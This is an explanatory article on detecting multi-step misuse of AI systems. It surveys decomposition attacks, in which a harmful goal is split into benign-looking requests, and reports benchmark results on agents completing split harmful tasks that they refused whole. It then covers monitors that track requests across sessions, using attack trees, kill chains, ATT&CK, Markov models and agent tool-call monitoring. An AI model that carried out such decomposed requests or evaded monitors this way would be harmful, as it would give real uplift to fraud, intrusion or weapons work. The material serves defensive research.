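# Detecting Multi-Step Misuse of AI Systems by Breaking an Attacker's Goal into Steps

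## Why checking one request at a time misses multi-step misuse

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and write text and software. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as email or a database so that it carries out tasks by itself, in which case it is called an agent. The companies that provide these models forbid their use for purposes such as weapons, computer break-ins and fraud, and run safeguards to prevent it. Most of these safeguards judge a single request or conversation, but a harmful project usually spans more than one. Someone trying to defraud an employer, for example, needs help with many separate tasks, most of which honest people also request every day.

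Detecting multi-step misuse means examining what a user's requests add up to, as well as each request on its own. A detector's designer breaks an attacker's goal into steps, or sub-goals, and the detector checks whether those steps accumulate across a user's requests. Much of the method comes from computer security, where defenders have long described intrusions as steps toward a goal.

### What the usual safeguards look at

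*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes two layers of defence around a typical AI system. The first is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. This layer is brittle, and researchers keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what it would normally refuse. The second layer is a monitor, a separate system that reads the model's traffic and flags or blocks misuse. The simplest monitors are input filters, which check the user's request, and output filters, which check the model's answer.

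Filters of this kind can work well for their intended purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair that held up against unfamiliar types of jailbreaks in automated tests, while raising the refusal rate by only 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 real conversations with Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) proposes checking each stretch of output in the context of the whole conversation, because some answers look harmless only in isolation.

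A filter that reads a whole conversation can still miss misuse spread across several. A session is one conversation or agent run, and the next session does not share its context. A stateless monitor judges each request or session alone, so even a filter that reads whole conversations is stateless if it starts from nothing when the user opens a new one. A stateful monitor uses evidence from earlier requests or sessions to judge later ones.

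Judging single requests more accurately would not be enough to catch multi-step misuse, because many of the requests involved are dual-use, meaning they can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Even a perfect judge that saw only one such request and knew nothing else about the user would probably allow it, and that would be the correct decision.

### The definition of a decomposition attack

A decomposition attack pursues a harmful goal through several requests, each of which looks acceptable alone. Pramod and colleagues give the idea a formal shape. Call the harmful goal h, and suppose that the user splits it into a sequence of requests q₁ to qₖ. The sequence is a decomposition of h if

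q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

The symbol ⊨ stands here for "is enough to accomplish". All the requests together accomplish the goal, and no single one does.

These two conditions cover what the requests achieve but not how they look. A request can fall well short of h and still trigger any filter that checks it, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden also needs the monitor to flag none of the qᵢ. Real splits may not hide the harm so well. Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful tasks that earlier researchers had divided into between three and thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and had a model play the agent's side. In many of the resulting transcripts, the agent did something concretely harmful several requests before the final goal came within reach, which gives a monitor more evidence than the definition suggests.

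The problem predates current agents. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that a user can collect permissible answers from separate contexts and assemble them into something the provider would never have allowed. It recommended treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) argued that filters miss such attacks because they check whether each output is permissible, while the attacker benefits from what he can infer from all the outputs together. It also showed that any defence that limits this kind of leakage makes the model less useful to honest users.

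### Two cases from 2025

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites two real events as motivation. In January 2025, a man who had used ChatGPT while planning set off an explosion in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. Seven people had minor injuries (Fortune, 2025), and only the perpetrator died. According to Brown and colleagues, he asked ChatGPT for separate pieces of background information rather than asking directly how to build a bomb.

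The case shows what the problem looks like better than it shows how dangerous it is. OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity. If so, ChatGPT may have added little to what he could have found with a search engine. These accounts also don't establish that he split up his questions to get past a filter, since people ordinarily ask about a project one piece at a time as they work on it.

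The other case, described in OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), involved more deliberate deception. The operators of a group of accounts applied for remote jobs under false identities, in a pattern resembling schemes that others have linked to North Korea. They used OpenAI's models at every stage of recruitment, from writing résumés and cover letters to inventing referees and answering interview questions. Those who appeared to have been hired then used the models to do the work.

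A request for a cover letter looks ordinary on its own. Some of the other requests were more suspicious, such as those for cover stories to explain why a new employee avoided video calls, and a filter might have caught them. But only someone who can look at the applicant, the referee and the employee together can see the whole fraud. OpenAI banned dozens of accounts after an investigation, and said it had seen only a small part of the activity. Brown and colleagues conclude that the provider had to reason over many sequences of requests from different users, which no stateless monitor does.

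### How much the model helps

Whether any of this matters depends on what the attacker could have done anyway. The usual term is uplift: the extra help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available means would give. Brown and colleagues make it measurable by assuming an attacker with two models. One is strong and has safeguards. The other is weaker, complies with anything, and runs on the attacker's own machine. For a set of harmful tasks T, the uplift is

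Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack(T) is the share of tasks that the attacker gets right with the strong model's help, and r_weak(T) is the share that the weak model gets right when the attacker simply asks it.

Measuring uplift requires tasks that weak models can't already do, and Brown and colleagues found most existing misuse tests too easy to meet that requirement. Others contained little that a provider would want to refuse. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of one leading set of questions about hazardous knowledge. So they generated thousands of new multiple-choice questions and kept a question only if strong models without strict safeguards all gave the same answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four runs out of five. About 1% met all three conditions, leaving 50 questions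 in biology. They made another 15 in cybersecurity, where the uplift was smaller.

On the biology questions, splitting the task removed most of the protection that refusals had provided. Asking GPT-5 directly produced correct answers to 1.3% of the questions, but having a weak model break up the questions and combine GPT-5's replies raised this to 45.3%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3.0% and 41.6%. The strong models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o3-mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and newer releases have since replaced most of them.

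Uplift is measured from the weak model's own score, so those jumps don't yet show it. Brown and colleagues report that comparison for several larger open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download). When the attacker's own model was Llama 3.1 405B, help from GPT-5 raised the score from 34% to 71%, an uplift of 37 points, though the starting score was low partly because of Llama's own refusals. On the same 50 questions, Qwen3 235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5. Any published uplift figure is likely to shrink as free models improve, although Brown and colleagues note that a provider's faster hardware or better tools could still help an attacker who has an equally good model.

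### How well a filter does on single requests

A monitor typically gives each item a score for suspicion and flags whatever passes a threshold. Three rates describe the result:

- Recall is the share of real attacks that the monitor flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless users or conversations that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real attacks, and it falls when attackers are rare.

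Lowering a monitor's threshold raises both its recall and its false-positive rate. A provider can tolerate interrupting only a small part of its legitimate traffic, so Pramod and colleagues cap the false-positive rate at 10% and measure the monitor's recall under that cap.

Researchers use the AUC (area under the curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

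Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 8B, an off-the-shelf filter from Meta, on one request at a time. It reached an AUC of 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces of decomposed questions. An AUC of 0.60 means that when the filter compared one of these pieces with a harmless request, it rated the harmless request as more suspicious about 40% of the time. After they trained the filter on a fifth of the prompts, its AUC rose to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for decomposed requests. This setup heavily favored the defender, because the same attacking model produced both the training and test prompts.

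The filter's score of 0.60 reflects how similar the requests in the test were. A request counted as harmful if it came from a question that safety-trained models refuse, and as harmless if it came from a question on similarly hazardous subjects that they answer, so the filter had to separate technical questions from other technical questions. It would presumably score better on ordinary chatbot traffic, such as requests for recipes and homework help, but a working biologist's questions look a lot like the harmless half of this test. Each request also inherited its label from its parent question, so some requests labeled "harmful" may have contained nothing harmful, and no amount of training would let a filter detect harm in those. That is a reason to judge users by their accumulated requests, as Brown and colleagues go on to do.

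### Newer evidence from agents

Multi-step misuse is more dangerous with agents, because the model can carry out the steps as well as explain them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful office and software tasks in a simulated company. It tests seven agents on each task, both whole and split into pieces, with the conversation wiped between pieces. Six of the seven, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but only 6% to 17% of the split ones, even though refusing a single piece counted as refusing the task. Full completion rose from at most 3% of whole tasks to between 43% and 68% of split ones. When a split task failed, it was usually because the agent could not work the software.

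Kothamasu and colleagues also ran the individual pieces through three current filters, which labelled about 97% of them benign. This shows that an automated process can produce harmless-looking pieces for a wide range of tasks. The test was a check that the pieces looked harmless, as intended, so it does not measure how often a real attacker's requests would pass.

A single message can still show a lot about a multi-step attack if it records what the agent does. Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor that saw only the agent's current message, including any action it was taking. On decomposed tasks it reached an AUC of 0.90, against 0.96 for a monitor that read everything so far. With false positives capped at 10%, the two caught 78% and 96% of the attacks. Memory therefore adds less when the monitor can see actions, though it is still useful. These figures need some caution because one model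 wrote all the agent messages and simulated all the tools. They also depend on there being an action to inspect, and when a chatbot only answers questions, the monitor can't see what the user does with the answers.

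## Attack trees, kill chains and catalogues of techniques

A detector's designer must list the goals to look for and the steps that lead to them before the detector can judge whether a user's requests together serve one of those goals. Security engineers already had several ways to do this. An attack tree breaks a goal into combinations of steps, a kill chain puts the stages of an attack in a fixed order, and a catalogue lists methods that attackers have used. The choice affects what the detector can find, because an attack that fits one description may not fit another.

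### Attack trees

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, proposed drawing an attacker's goal as a tree. The root is the goal, and below it are the subgoals that would achieve it. These are divided into further subgoals, down to the leaves, which the analyst does not divide further. The attacker needs only one of the subgoals under an OR node but all of those under an AND node.

Schneier's example is opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. These are alternatives, so they belong under an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which is an AND node because the attacker has to both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say the combination.

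An analyst can then give each leaf a value and work upward. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest subgoal and an AND node takes the sum. Schneier used this to test a countermeasure, which can raise the attacker's cost only to that of the next-cheapest attack. Among the attacks on his imaginary safe that need no special equipment, the cheapest is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the safe's owner pays this person more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can threaten the person instead.

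An attack tree contains only the attacks its author thought of. Schneier recommended giving the tree to someone else to add more, over several months if necessary, and accepted that an attack could still be missing. A finished tree can be reused as a branch of a larger one. For instance, a tree for phishing could be one branch of a tree for stealing a company's data.

### A phishing campaign as a tree

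Phishing means sending messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. A simple tree for a phishing campaign looks like this:

- Run a phishing campaign (AND)
  - R: find targets
  - M: write a message
  - Have something for the message to deliver (OR)
    - Imitation login page (AND)
      - P: build the page
      - H: host it
    - A: prepare a malicious attachment

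The attacker needs R, M, and either A or both P and H, which can be written as R AND M AND ((P AND H) OR A).

Schneier did not formally define what such a tree means, and Mantel and Probst (2019) note that other researchers criticised the resulting ambiguity. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) supplied a definition, in which a tree stands for the set of attacks it allows and each attack is a collection of leaves. A leaf by itself allows one attack, which consists of that leaf. An OR node allows every attack that any of its subgoals allows. An AND node allows every attack formed by combining one attack from each of its subgoals.

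Applied from the bottom of the phishing tree, these rules give:

1. P AND H allows one attack, {P, H}.
2. (P AND H) OR A allows two, {P, H} and {A}.
3. Joining R and M to each of those gives {R, M, P, H} and {R, M, A}.

Both sets are minimal, meaning that if any step is removed, the remaining steps are not enough to reach the root. Some trees also produce sets with surplus steps, and an analyst who wants only minimal sets can discard any set that contains a smaller one. Mauw and Oostdijk also count repeated leaves, for attacks that require the same step twice, but the phishing tree has none.

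The minimal sets show a defender which steps to block. Blocking R or M would stop the campaign whichever method the attacker chose. Blocking only P would stop him from using a login page, but he could send an attachment instead. To stop the campaign without blocking R or M, the defender has to block A and at least one of P and H.

Mauw and Oostdijk deliberately left time out of their definition. The set {R, M, A} shows which three steps the attacker needs, but not their order.

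### How costs and probabilities pass up the tree

Suppose the steps of the phishing campaign take an attacker the following hours of work, all invented for illustration: R 2, M 1, P 4, H 3 and A 5. The login page takes 4 + 3 = 7 hours and the attachment takes 5, so the OR node has the value 5. The whole campaign takes 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 hours. Now suppose an AI company makes the attachment harder to get, so that A takes 20 hours. The attacker switches to the login page and the campaign takes 10 hours, only 2 more than before, although the company added 15 hours to step A.

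If steps succeed or fail independently, the probability of completing an AND node is the product of the probabilities of its parts. For an OR node, it is the highest of the options' probabilities if the attacker tries only the option most likely to succeed, or the probability that at least one works if he tries them all.

Suppose the attacker has a 0.5 chance of completing both R and M, a 0.5 chance of succeeding with the login page and a 0.5 chance with the attachment. If he tries both the page and the attachment, at least one works with probability 0.75, so the campaign succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Treating the minimal sets as independent would overestimate this, because both contain R and M and so often fail together. Each set succeeds with probability 0.25, so that calculation would give 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44.

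Mauw and Oostdijk worked out when this kind of disagreement cannot happen. Write △ for the rule that combines values at an AND node and ▽ for the rule at an OR node. Provided that grouping and order make no difference to either rule, the tree and its list of attacks always give the same answer if

x △ (y ▽ z) = (x △ y) ▽ (x △ z).

The lowest cost meets this condition, because adding x to the smaller of y and z is the same as taking the smaller of x + y and x + z. The chance that at least one option works does not meet it. Neither does the cost of defending against every attack, which is Mauw and Oostdijk's own counterexample, because working from the list can count the cost of blocking a shared step twice.

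Even when the calculation is correct, the result depends on the values assigned to the leaves. Schneier's method of working upward from the leaves resembles fault trees, which engineers use to analyse accidental failures. Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019), who surveyed twenty years of work on attack trees, are certain that fault trees inspired it. Unlike a failing component, however, an attacker chooses his route and changes it when something blocks him, so estimates of his costs are often easier to defend than estimates of his probabilities.

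### The intrusion kill chain

In US military doctrine, a kill chain is the process of finding and striking a target. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted the idea at the defence company Lockheed Martin to describe intrusions into computer networks. They had in mind well-funded groups that attack the same organisations for years. Their chain has seven stages:

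1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: he packages harmful software in something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery: he gets the package to the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the harmful code runs, usually by taking advantage of a software flaw.
5. Installation: the code installs a backdoor, which gives the intruder lasting access.
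6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts the intruder, who can then direct it.
7. Actions on objectives: he does what he came to do, such as stealing data.

Hutchins and colleagues argued that the intruder has to get through every stage, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary." They also argued that analysts who detect an intrusion at one stage can assume the earlier stages succeeded, and should reconstruct them to block the next attempt at an earlier stage.

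Their evidence is a case from March 2009. Lockheed Martin's incident team caught a malicious attachment in an email about an aerospace conference, and a similar email arrived the next day. A third email came almost three weeks later, with a new sender, a new subject and an attack on a software flaw unknown to both the software's maker and the defenders. But it passed through the same internet address as the second email and carried the same backdoor as both earlier ones. Defenders linked it to the earlier attempts and stopped it.

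The case supports the claim that an attacker who improves one stage but repeats the others gains little if defenders recognise those. However, it is a single example chosen by the company's own staff, so it cannot show how often attackers change every stage at once. An attacker who is stopped once can also try again. Hutchins and colleagues expected this and recommended defences at as many stages as possible.

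A designer could also write the phishing campaign as a chain, such as find the targets (R), build the page (P), host it (H), then write the message (M). An attacker might well work in that order, but could also write the message first, or use an attachment (A), which takes fewer steps and isn't in the chain. A detector that expected the steps in this order could miss either variation.

The chain also makes breaking any one stage look more effective than it is. In attack-tree terms, a kill chain is a single AND node whose steps are ordered. Removing one step defeats {R, M, P, H}, as Hutchins and colleagues' argument implies, but the attacker may still be able to use {R, M, A}.

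### Is the kill chain too linear?

The standard criticism of the kill chain is that real intrusions do not move neatly from one stage to the next. An intruder with a stolen password can log in without exploiting any software flaw, and a dishonest employee starts out inside the network. Once inside, intruders often repeat a cycle of exploring, gaining privileges and moving to another machine. Hutchins and colleagues put moving between machines in the last of their seven stages, which covers almost everything an intruder does after getting in and establishing control.

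One response was the Unified Kill Chain, which Paul Pols created in 2017 by combining Lockheed Martin's model with MITRE's catalogue of techniques. It has 18 phases, covering activity both outside and inside the defended network. An attack may include any of these phases but need not include all of them. The model covers the later part of an intrusion in much more detail than Lockheed Martin's does. But it is still an ordered sequence, and adding phases does not show which combinations of them would be enough for the attacker to succeed.

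Another response is that the chain works well as a planning aid. Hutchins and colleagues made a grid of the seven stages and six things a defender can do, including detecting, blocking and deceiving the intruder, and used it to look for gaps. MITRE (2012) suggested defences for each stage. A US Senate investigation used the chain to examine the 2013 data theft from the retailer Target, and identified several stages at which the company's controls had failed to prevent or detect the attack.

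This is a good argument for using the chain as a checklist, because if an attacker skips a stage, the defence prepared for that stage goes unused but the others still work. It is a weaker argument for using the chain as a detection rule, because a detector that waits for the skipped stage may never raise an alarm. Lockheed Martin also hasn't given up the stronger reading, since its *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain* describes the stages as what adversaries "must complete" to achieve their objective.

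### MITRE ATT&CK

ATT&CK is a free catalogue of attackers' behaviour. MITRE, an American not-for-profit organisation, began it in 2013 to test how well defenders could detect intruders already inside a network. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain how it works in *MITRE ATT&CK*. A tactic is the reason for an action, such as gaining initial access or stealing passwords. A technique is a way of achieving a tactic, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. A procedure is how a particular attacker carried out a technique or sub-technique.

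Phishing, for example, is a technique under the initial access tactic, with separate sub-techniques for attachments and links. These correspond roughly to the two branches of the OR node in the phishing tree. Finding targets fits under the reconnaissance tactic, and hosting the page fits under resource development.

MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that ATT&CK, unlike the kill chain, does not put its tactics in a fixed order. An intruder's aims change during an operation, so the tactics are unordered and some may never occur. O'Reilly's *The Adversary's Modus Operandi* adds that the sequence varies with the target and with the attacker's skills and resources. A reader could easily mistake ATT&CK's main chart for a timeline, because it shows the tactics in columns from reconnaissance on the left to impact on the right.

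Strom and colleagues also warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist. Many techniques involve everyday actions. Intruders run a standard Windows command that displays a computer's network settings, but so does anyone trying to fix a connection, and an alert every time would swamp the analysts. Strom and colleagues suggest that recording such events for later reference may be enough. A stateful monitor can treat dual-use requests the same way, keeping weak evidence without acting on it yet.

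ATT&CK has gaps because it relies mainly on public reports, and victims never publish most incidents. Its categories also change. MITRE's *Updates* (April 2026) split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, and *Updates* (October 2026) added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and techniques that involve AI. Anyone who uses ATT&CK to label a detector's training data has to keep those labels up to date.

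A more basic limitation is that the catalogue does not list which combinations of techniques are enough to reach a goal. Someone who has used five techniques may be close to stealing a company's data or nowhere near it. To tell the difference, a designer has to combine the entries into something like a tree.

### Attack graphs and partial orders

An attack graph shows the order of steps, which an attack tree leaves out. In a common version, each point represents a situation the attacker could be in, and each arrow represents an action that moves the attacker to another situation. Any path from the starting point to the goal is a possible attack. A graph can also show alternatives, but it grows quickly. The phishing campaign has only five steps, but there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of steps that an attacker might have completed so far.

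A partial order is more compact because it records only which steps must come before which others. The notation a ≺ b means that step a must come before step b. No step comes before itself, and if a ≺ b and b ≺ c, then a ≺ c. If neither of two steps has to come before the other, they can happen in either order. Some researchers have added this kind of ordering to attack trees with a sequential AND, a node that requires all its subgoals in a given order.

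In the phishing campaign, four steps can be ordered in 24 ways. If the attacker has to build the login page before he can host it (P ≺ H), 12 orders remain for {R, M, P, H}. If he also tailors the message to particular people, he has to find them first (R ≺ M), and 6 orders remain. The attachment version, {R, M, A}, has 3 orders when R ≺ M. An attacker therefore has nine ways to work through the campaign without wasted steps, and the chain R, P, H, M is one of them.

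| Model | Order | Alternatives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tree | None, unless the author adds a sequential AND | Shown at OR nodes | Attacks that the author did not think of |
| Kill chain | One fixed order | None at the level of stages | Attacks that skip, repeat or reorder stages |
| ATT&CK | None | Several techniques for each tactic | Unreported methods, and which combinations are enough |
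| Attack graph | The order along each path | Shown as different paths | Situations and actions outside the graph |
| Partial order | Only the order that the steps require | None, so each minimal set needs its own | Steps and routes that the author left out |

For multi-step misuse, an attack tree is probably the best starting point, because it shows both the alternative ways to reach the attacker's goal and the combinations of steps that are sufficient to reach it. A designer can take some of the tree's leaves from ATT&CK and add a partial order where one step depends on another.

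### What changes when the defender sees requests

These frameworks come from defenders who could watch the system under attack, but an AI provider often sees only what its users ask for and what the model gives them.

The order of requests is much freer than the order of events on a network, because a user can ask about a step without having completed the one before. A backdoor cannot contact its owner before someone has installed it, but a user can ask how to host a page before asking for the page, or get a draft of a message before deciding who will receive it. The rule P ≺ H limits how he runs the campaign, but he can still ask for help in any of the 24 orders. Agents are a partial exception. An agent working on a live target has to get into a system before it can copy files from it, so the order of its actions reveals something about its progress.

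Hutchins and colleagues' inference from later steps back to earlier ones also fails for requests to an AI model. On a network, finding a backdoor is good evidence that someone delivered it. A user who asks about hosting a web page without ever having asked for an imitation login page may have built one himself or got it from another model, but far more likely he just wants a website. A step inventory, the record of which steps a user has obtained so far, covers only the help that the provider has seen, so an attacker may already have a step that is missing from it.

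For the same reason, refusing one step does less to stop an attack than breaking one link in a kill chain. The attacker loses only the model's uplift on that step, as with the bribe in Schneier's example. Measuring uplift step by step would therefore help a designer choose which parts of a tree to guard.

The provider could get an earlier warning than the victim. Reconnaissance and weaponization mostly happen outside the victim's network, where its defenders can't see them, but an attacker may well ask an AI model for help with both. The evidence at that stage is usually weaker, though, because nothing has happened to anyone yet and many of the requests are dual-use.

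Turning requests into steps also takes more judgement. Lockheed Martin's team could check whether two emails carried an identical backdoor, but a request for an email telling staff to update their passwords might be M, or it might come from the IT department. Several steps can also share one request, or one step can be spread over several, so the designer has to decide how broadly to define each step. If M means "write a persuasive email", a large share of honest users will complete it every week. If it means one particular kind of email, the detector will miss the step when an attacker writes a different kind.

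## Detectors that follow the order of the steps

Once a monitor has matched a user's requests to steps, it still has to judge what those steps mean together. One approach is to treat a user as more suspicious the more closely his steps follow the order expected of an attacker. Network security researchers have worked on a similar problem since about 2000, trying to reconstruct whole attacks from the separate traces that intruders leave.

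### Linking separate alerts

An intrusion detection system watches a network or computer and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. Each alert usually describes a single event, such as someone scanning a server for weaknesses. Even a medium-sized network produces many alerts, some of them false. Alert correlation is the task of working out which alerts belong to the same attack.

A program can link alerts that share an internet address or arrive close together, but simple rules like these produce many false alarms. Navarro, Deruyver and Parrend (2018), in *A Systematic Survey on Multi-step Attack Detection*, credit the research teams of Frédéric Cuppens and Peng Ning with a more informative method. For each type of attack, an analyst writes down the prerequisites, which must hold for the attack to succeed, and the consequences, which may hold if it does. The program then links two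 alerts when a consequence of the earlier one matches a prerequisite of the later one. For example, a scan can reveal a vulnerable service, and an intruder must know about the service before attacking it. *A Toolkit for Intrusion Alerts Correlation based on Prerequisites and Consequences* adds the conjecture that linked alerts are more likely to be real than isolated ones. If so, linking alerts would also help analysts discard false alarms.

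This method needs only a partial order, so the program can link two independent steps to a later one whichever of them came first.

The survey by Navarro and colleagues covers 181 publications, which describe 119 detection methods. About 41% of the publications use causal links of some kind, including the statistical models described below. The evidence that these methods work is weaker than the number of publications suggests. By far the most popular test was DARPA 2000, a public dataset that contains two versions of much the same attack, and 67% of the publications had no fully reproducible experiment. The survey gives several reasons not to rely on the order of events. Attackers don't have to follow a precise sequence, they may add actions just to confuse the defender, months can pass between stages, and logs can record events in the wrong order.

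### Inferring the plan behind the steps

Plan recognition means inferring someone's goal from his actions. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) applied it to intruders who hide some of what they do. The program starts with a plan library, which lists goals, the steps that achieve them, and which steps must come before others. To steal information, an intruder scans the system, breaks in, gains full control, copies the data and deletes the logs that would reveal him. To vandalise a website, he scans the system, breaks in, changes a page and deletes the logs.

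At any moment, the intruder has a pending set, which contains the steps that his earlier steps have made possible. When he takes one of these steps, the program removes it from the set and adds any steps that it makes possible. The program does this for each goal the intruder might have and works out which goals best explain what he has done.

The same reasoning can fill in steps that nobody saw. Suppose the program sees a break-in and then finds that someone has deleted the logs, and it allows for up to three unseen actions. The intruder must have scanned the system before breaking in, and must have carried out the deletion. That leaves room for at most one more unseen action, which gives nine possible histories:

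- One contains no further action, and fits either theft or vandalism.
- Four contain a second scan, which would mean that the intruder has two goals.
- Two contain a step that gains full control, and fit only theft.
- Two contain a changed web page, and fit only vandalism.

The program rates theft and vandalism as equally likely. If it detected the intruder taking full control of the machine, it would identify theft as the goal.

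This is more flexible than waiting for the next link in a kill chain, because the program tracks several goals at once and accepts any order that the library allows. Geib and Goldman illustrated the approach with small examples and did not measure how often it was right. They also assumed that every report was true and arrived in the correct order. The program can recognise only the goals in its library.

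An AI provider could not infer unseen steps as confidently, because a user can ask about a late step without having done the earlier ones.

### Hidden Markov models

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability of moving from each state to each of the others. The next state depends only on the current one. In a hidden Markov model, the observer cannot see the states and infers them from the signals they produce. When the model describes an intrusion, the states are the stages of the attack and the signals are usually alerts.

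The model needs three sets of numbers:

- The initial probability πᵢ is the chance that the attack begins in stage i.
- The transition probability aᵢⱼ is the chance that an attacker in stage i will be in stage j at the next observation.
- The emission probability bⱼ(o) is the chance that stage j produces the observation o.

The forward algorithm uses these numbers to update the probability of each stage whenever something new arrives. If αₜ(j) is the weight on stage j after observation number t, the update is

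αₜ(j) = bⱼ(oₜ) × Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) aᵢⱼ.

This example of one update uses invented numbers and only two stages, exploring and stealing. After the alerts so far, the monitor assigns a probability of 0.8 to exploring and 0.2 to stealing. An intruder who is exploring has a 0.7 chance of still exploring at the next alert and a 0.3 chance of having started to steal. An intruder who is stealing has a 0.9 chance of still stealing and a 0.1 chance of having gone back to exploring. The next alert reports a large upload. An alert has a 0.1 chance of reporting one if the intruder is exploring and a 0.5 chance if the intruder is stealing.

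1. Before taking the new alert into account, the monitor predicts the stage. Exploring gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, and stealing gets 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42.
2. It multiplies each prediction by the chance of an upload alert. Exploring becomes 0.58 × 0.1 = 0.058, and stealing becomes 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21.
3. It divides both by their total, 0.268, so that they add up to 1. Exploring now has a probability of 0.22 and stealing 0.78.

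A single alert raised the probability of stealing from 0.20 to 0.78, partly because uploads are typical of that stage and partly because the intruder was likely to move on to it anyway.

The total in the last step, 0.268, is the model's probability of an upload alert at that point. Multiplying the totals for all the alerts in a series gives the probability of that series if an attack is under way. A detector can compare this with the probability of the same series under a model of harmless activity. It needs either that comparison or a harmless state inside the model, because otherwise the model assumes there is an attack and estimates only how far it has progressed.

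Holgado, Villagra and Vazquez (2020), in *Real-Time Multistep Attack Prediction Based on Hidden Markov Models*, built a system of this kind. Its hidden states are the phases of a particular type of attack, and its observations are alerts that the system has matched to groups of known software flaws. After training, it uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the most likely sequence of phases and the forward-backward algorithm to estimate the probability of each phase. It also estimates how close the attack is to completion. Holgado and colleagues report that it made predictions in real time, but they tested it on a virtual distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. This is weak evidence that it would follow a patient human intruder.

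*Architectures for Detecting Interleaved Multi-stage Network Attacks* (2018) explains that hidden Markov models suit the problem because their mathematics is manageable and they can learn the transition probabilities from data. *Deep Recurrent Hidden Markov Learning Framework for Multi-Stage Advanced Persistent Threat Prediction* (2026) combines these models with deep learning, and describes an earlier system that placed decoys along an intruder's expected path. *PARD-SSM* (2026) also treats the central problem of network defence as inferring an attack's hidden stage early enough to stop it.

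### The phishing campaign as a Markov chain

If a monitor can label each request with a step, it can leave out the hidden stages and use an ordinary Markov chain. In the kill-chain version of the phishing campaign, for example, the attacker's steps are finding targets (R), building an imitation login page (P), hosting it (H) and writing the message (M).

Suppose an attacker's next request is for the expected step with probability 0.7 and for each of the other three with probability 0.1. After M, the expected step is M again. For harmless users, each of the four steps always has probability 0.25. These numbers are made up for illustration.

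The monitor now sees all four steps in the order R, P, H, M. If both kinds of user are equally likely to start with R, the first request makes no difference. The other three have a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343 for an attacker and 0.25³ ≈ 0.0156 for a harmless user. Seeing them in this order therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by

(0.7 / 0.25)³ = 2.8³ ≈ 22.

The probability of an attack after the odds rise by a factor of 22 depends on the starting odds. If one in ten users whose requests match these steps is an attacker, the probability rises from 10% to about 71%. If only one in a thousand is, it rises from 0.1% to about 2%, and if a monitor flagged everyone with this sequence, about 98% of its flags would be wrong.

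The factor also depends heavily on how closely attackers follow the order. If the expected step has a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, the factor falls from 22 to about 4. An unexpected step counts as evidence against an attack, so an attacker who asked for the same things in reverse would look safer than a typical honest user.

Harmless work has an order too. Someone setting up a genuine website will usually build a page before hosting it. If harmless users go from P to H half the time, that transition multiplies the odds by only 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, and the whole sequence by about 11. A designer who treats harmless requests as random will therefore overestimate how strong the evidence from the order is. A step inventory, which ignores order, avoids both problems but loses any evidence the order contains.

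### ChainWatch

An agent's actions give a sequence detector more information than a chatbot's answers do, because some actions depend on earlier ones. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. A program called an MCP server provides the tools, and the agent calls them to do things such as read a file or send a message. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a monitor that sits between the agent and these servers and reads every call and response.

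ChainWatch describes an attack as six stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker finds out which tools are available.
2. Trust building: ordinary calls make the session look normal.
3. Injection: malicious instructions enter the session, often through a tool's output.
4. Escalation: the calls become more sensitive, for example by moving from reading to writing.
5. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other servers or agents.
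6. Exfiltration: data leaves the system.

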